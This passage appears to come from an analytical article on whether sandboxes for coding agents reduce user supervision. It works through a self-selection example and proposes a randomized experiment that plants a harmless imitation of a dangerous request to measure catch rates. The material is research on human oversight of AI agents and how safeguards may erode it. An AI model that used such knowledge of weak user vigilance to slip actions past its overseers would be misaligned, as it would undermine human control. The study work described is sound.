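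Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers want overnight runs and auto-approve 90% of their sessions, while the other 800 auto-approve 20%. Using a sandbox doesn't change either group's rate. If 80% of the overnight group and 10% of the others turn one on, the average auto-approval rates with and without a sandbox are as follows.

| | Overnight developers | Other developers | Sessions auto-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
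| With a sandbox | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Without a sandbox | 40 | 720 | 24% |

In this example, sandbox users auto-approve 43 percentage points more often than other users, even though the sandbox doesn't change anyone's behavior. Adjusting for experience wouldn't remove the gap if new and experienced users were equally likely to plan overnight runs. A researcher would have to know what each developer was already planning to do when they turned on the sandbox.

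Comparing the same employees before and after their company imposes a setting on everyone would remove the effect of individuals choosing to adopt it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic, and GitHub lets companies enforce Copilot's sandbox centrally. But the company still chooses when to make the change, and may make it just as a better model arrives or staff begin to complain about prompts.

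### How random assignment would help

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a sandbox or checkpoint and measures how closely people supervise a coding agent. Nobody, including Cursor, appears to have published an analysis of a staggered rollout either.

None of the closest studies tests the effect of changing a safeguard. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers didn't vary safeguards, and Yan's varied the prompts of an office assistant. Baumann and colleagues compare sessions by how much of the code the agent wrote and find that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, but they don't compare sandboxed sessions with others. Anthropic's report on expertise covers about 235,000 people but averages 1.7 sessions each, too few to compare most people's behavior before and after a launch.

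A vendor could run the missing experiment by turning the sandbox on for a random half of its users. In the example with 1,000 developers, each half would contain about 100 people who want overnight runs and 400 who don't. Both halves would auto-approve about 34% of their sessions, and the vendor would correctly conclude that the sandbox had no effect. The vendor would have to count everyone in the half they were assigned to, including people who later changed the setting, because leaving those people out would bring back self-selection.

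Claude Code's sandbox can either keep or drop the usual prompts, so three groups would be better than two: one with no sandbox, one with the sandbox and all the usual prompts, and one with the sandbox but no prompts for contained commands. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the sandbox's boundary and what people believe about it, while any difference between the last two would come from dropping the prompts.

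The vendor could then plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous request that reaches outside the sandbox, so that all three groups have to answer it. The early catch rate among Anthropic's testers was 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 12%, the experiment would need about 775 people in each group, or roughly 2,300 in all, if each person saw one planted request. That is about twice the size of Anthropic's study but a very small fraction of any major coding agent's user base.

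Participants in this experiment would need to be working on their own projects, because a sandbox can't reduce the possible loss for paid testers with nothing of their own at stake. They would also need to know whether the sandbox was on. The vendor could randomly assign an older or newer model within each group and record how many sessions each person had already completed. It could then test whether the sandbox changes supervision less when the model is better or the user is more experienced.
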